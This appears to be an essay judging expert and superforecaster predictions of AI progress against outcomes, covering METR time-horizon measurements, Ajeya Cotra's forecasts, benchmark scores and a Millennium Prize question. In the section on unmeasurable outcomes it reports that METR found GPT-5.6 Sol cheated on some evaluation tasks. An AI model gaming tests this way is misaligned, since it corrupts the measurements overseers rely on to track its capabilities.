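The institute's newer panel has a shorter record, but one of its forecasts has already proved too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. Even if later problem sets are harder, the question will resolve at 33% or above because only the best score counts.

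A reader of the institute's post pointed out that these percentages came from few problems. The set had 15, so 33% is five correct answers. The four leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would get at least five out of 15 right about 16% of the time. A record is also the best result from many models and problem sets, so luck can raise it but never lower it. A forecast of a record on a small test should therefore have a longer upper tail.

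The post reports only the median for this question, which is not enough to tell whether 33% was beyond the panel's tail. Even the quartiles that the panel usually gives could show only that the outcome fell in the top quarter. Some panellists expected faster progress than the median suggests, as a quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon looked better at first. In May 2026, METR measured 3.1 hours, which was close to the experts' median of 3.4 hours for the end of the year but already above the public's median of 3 hours.

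These medians were close to what extending the older, slower trend would have given. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures are for the horizon at 50% success, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%. Starting from the record of 1.5 hours on 20 April, doubling every 210 days gives 3.5 hours at the end of December, while doubling every 135 days gives 5.6 hours.

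The same panel forecast much slower progress when asked for the date the horizon would reach a fixed length. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours, and the median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, which is 1.2 doublings, within about eight months, but allowed more than three years for the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 to 8 hours. Growing from 3.4 hours at the slow historical pace, the horizon would have reached 8 hours in September 2027.

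The question's format seems to have changed the forecast again, and here it made the forecast much less accurate. But some panellists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and group medians can conflict even when each person's answers are consistent.

### When nobody can measure the outcome

The check needs an agreed value of y, which has become hard to obtain for time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, then finds the task length where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Since May 2026, the page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests contain too few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts five tasks of 16 hours or more among 228.

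A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, ran into this limit. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the longest 50% horizon in January was about 5 hours, and slightly less than two doublings a year would have taken it to just under 20 hours by December. Recent progress might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20% and 80% quantiles of 15 and 40 hours.

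In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, and guessed that AI's time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

In January, Cotra gave a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, and seven weeks later, in March, her best guess was 100 hours. That outcome falls within the 20%, and a forecast that stops at the 80% quantile contains too little about the tail to be badly wrong about it. A lognormal curve fitted to her January median and 80% quantile gives 100 hours about a 1% chance, which would mean she had practically ruled it out, but the 1% comes from the curve and not from anything she stated.

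Nor can METR's data settle how good her forecast was. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains all three of her quantiles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was worse. METR found in June that the model had cheated on some tasks, and Metavert lists the estimates that follow from different ways of scoring the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | Compared with Cotra's January forecast |
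| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | Below the 20% quantile |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | Above the 80% quantile |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Nearly seven times the 80% quantile |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The title and summary of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describe abilities that matter for AI research as rising fast and getting harder to measure.

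A forecaster could try to fill the gap from other benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reconstructs time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, almost eight times the expert panel's median for the end of the year. The ratio of the jump to the trend in the running example is the same. In that example, 26.7 hours would be the 94% quantile, or the 99.7% quantile for the trend-only forecaster.

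Naam quotes the figure to criticise it. Data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work imply 80% horizons 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 and 9 minutes. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. The quoted figure and the internal estimates could both be right, since they describe different tasks. The panel's question was about METR's tasks, so the internal data can't resolve it, but the forecast is the wrong source for a reader who wants to know how capable an AI system would be at a company's own work.

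The answer to the panel's question could therefore stay close to the experts' median if the institute accepts only measurements that METR stands behind, but if it accepts reconstructions, the same forecast could look like one of the worst misses on record. METR's method also leaves room for smaller shifts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so questions about growth since a named model would be more robust than questions about hours.

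### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025 on whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. For 2030, the median probability was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

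In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Under the question's terms, this does not yet count as the event that was given a 20% chance of happening by 2030.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained when a Millennium Prize Problem counts as solved with AI. The Clay Institute must recognise the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

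A proof from November 2026 can't meet those conditions by the end of 2027. If a journal published it in early 2027, the wait would end in early 2029, leaving less than two years before the 2030 deadline. When Mayland spoke, the Clay Institute had recognised only one Millennium problem as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, and that recognition came seven years after publication. With the same delay, the question would resolve "no" for 2030 and "yes" for 2040.

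So the 20% depended on both AI's mathematical ability and the Clay Institute's speed in recognising a proof. A forecaster who saw a 50% chance of a published proof by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that the Institute would then recognise it in time, would have answered 20%. So would a forecaster who gave a proof a 20% chance and thought recognition almost certain. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, with 2027 so low because of the two-year rule. He will score almost perfectly on that date, even though the mathematics was done before it.

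The biggest influence on Mayland's higher numbers was a remark at the start of 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether to believe it, and guessed that many panellists had not given it much weight. An AI proof came about four months after the date the remark implied, though press reports had suggested that Hassabis had a different problem in mind. This is one prediction by one executive, and company leaders have every reason to promise too much, so it is weak evidence that such remarks are reliable, but it shows the kind of information a panel's median can leave out.

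### A fast trend or a jump

A forecast can turn out too low even when there was no jump to miss. Suppose a forecaster believes that time horizons double every 210 days, but they actually double every 135 days. After one year the outcome is twice the forecast, and after three years it is more than seven times the forecast. That is nearly the size of the jump in the running example, even though progress followed a smooth curve throughout.

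Most of the forecast misses up to 2025 do not look like the result of sudden leaps in capability. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt judged that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but had not included any very large jumps, despite much larger training runs. He had thought there were reasonable arguments for a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by then, but the actual record was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

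Some forecasts were also too high. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, noted that its curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August, and the record was only 1.5 hours the following April. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by a date when the best score was about 75%. By Naam's figures, its curve for 2026 is about three times higher than the horizons reconstructed from Epoch's index.

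Traders were no better at predicting which way the trend would turn. A small play-money market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, divided the possible 50% horizons into six brackets. Its prices implied a 30% chance of 16 hours or more in September 2025, but only 15% by December, when its median had fallen from between 11 and 12 hours to about 9. In February, half a year before the deadline, Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours. The boundary between the top two brackets is 24 hours, well inside the range that METR can't measure reliably, so even a clear surge might not have shown which of the two was correct.

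Extending a trend is therefore a strong starting point, but the forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. The long-run rate was too slow for 2025 and, in Cotra's view, for 2026, while the accelerating curve was too fast. A forecaster who had mixed the two, with most of the weight on doubling times between 135 and 210 days and some on much faster growth, would have had a distribution wide enough for both years. That distribution would have had a long upper tail even if the forecaster gave no weight to a sudden leap.

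Measuring ability by how long tasks take people can also create an apparent jump. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. For tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length adds almost no difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improved across this range would show a large increase in its time horizon while its ability rose only modestly. Above half an hour, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to a straight line, so this effect can't explain the gains of 2026.

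### Forecasts that fall due by 2030

Most of the panel's remaining forecasts are about how widely people use AI rather than what it can do. The table gives the median expert's forecasts for 2030.

| Quantity | Earlier level | Forecast for 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | not given | 75% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% |
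| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship daily | 6% | 15% |
| Yearly private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion |

If the pattern in Prieto's data continues, the first forecast will be too low and at least some of the others too high. Driverless cars will provide a clean test of extrapolation. Mayland assumed that their share would double every year from 0.27%, and so forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. Mayland suspects that the other panellists expected the cars to spread as fast as AI improves, and overlooked the time it takes to satisfy regulators city by city.

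One question in the 2022 tournament comes closer to covering a sudden capability jump. It is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result would favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he doesn't.

The panel has published at least one true tail quantile. It asked when there would first be three companies with at most five full-time employees each and reported values of at least $10 billion. The median forecaster in every group gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027, and the median dates for a 50% chance fell between 2031 and 2033. Companies that small could hardly be worth so much unless AI did most of their work, so this is also a forecast about AI capability. If it happens by the end of 2027, the outcome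 will fall in the earliest 5% of the panel's distribution. If it doesn't, as the panel expects, the result will barely distinguish a forecaster who said 5% from one who said 1%.
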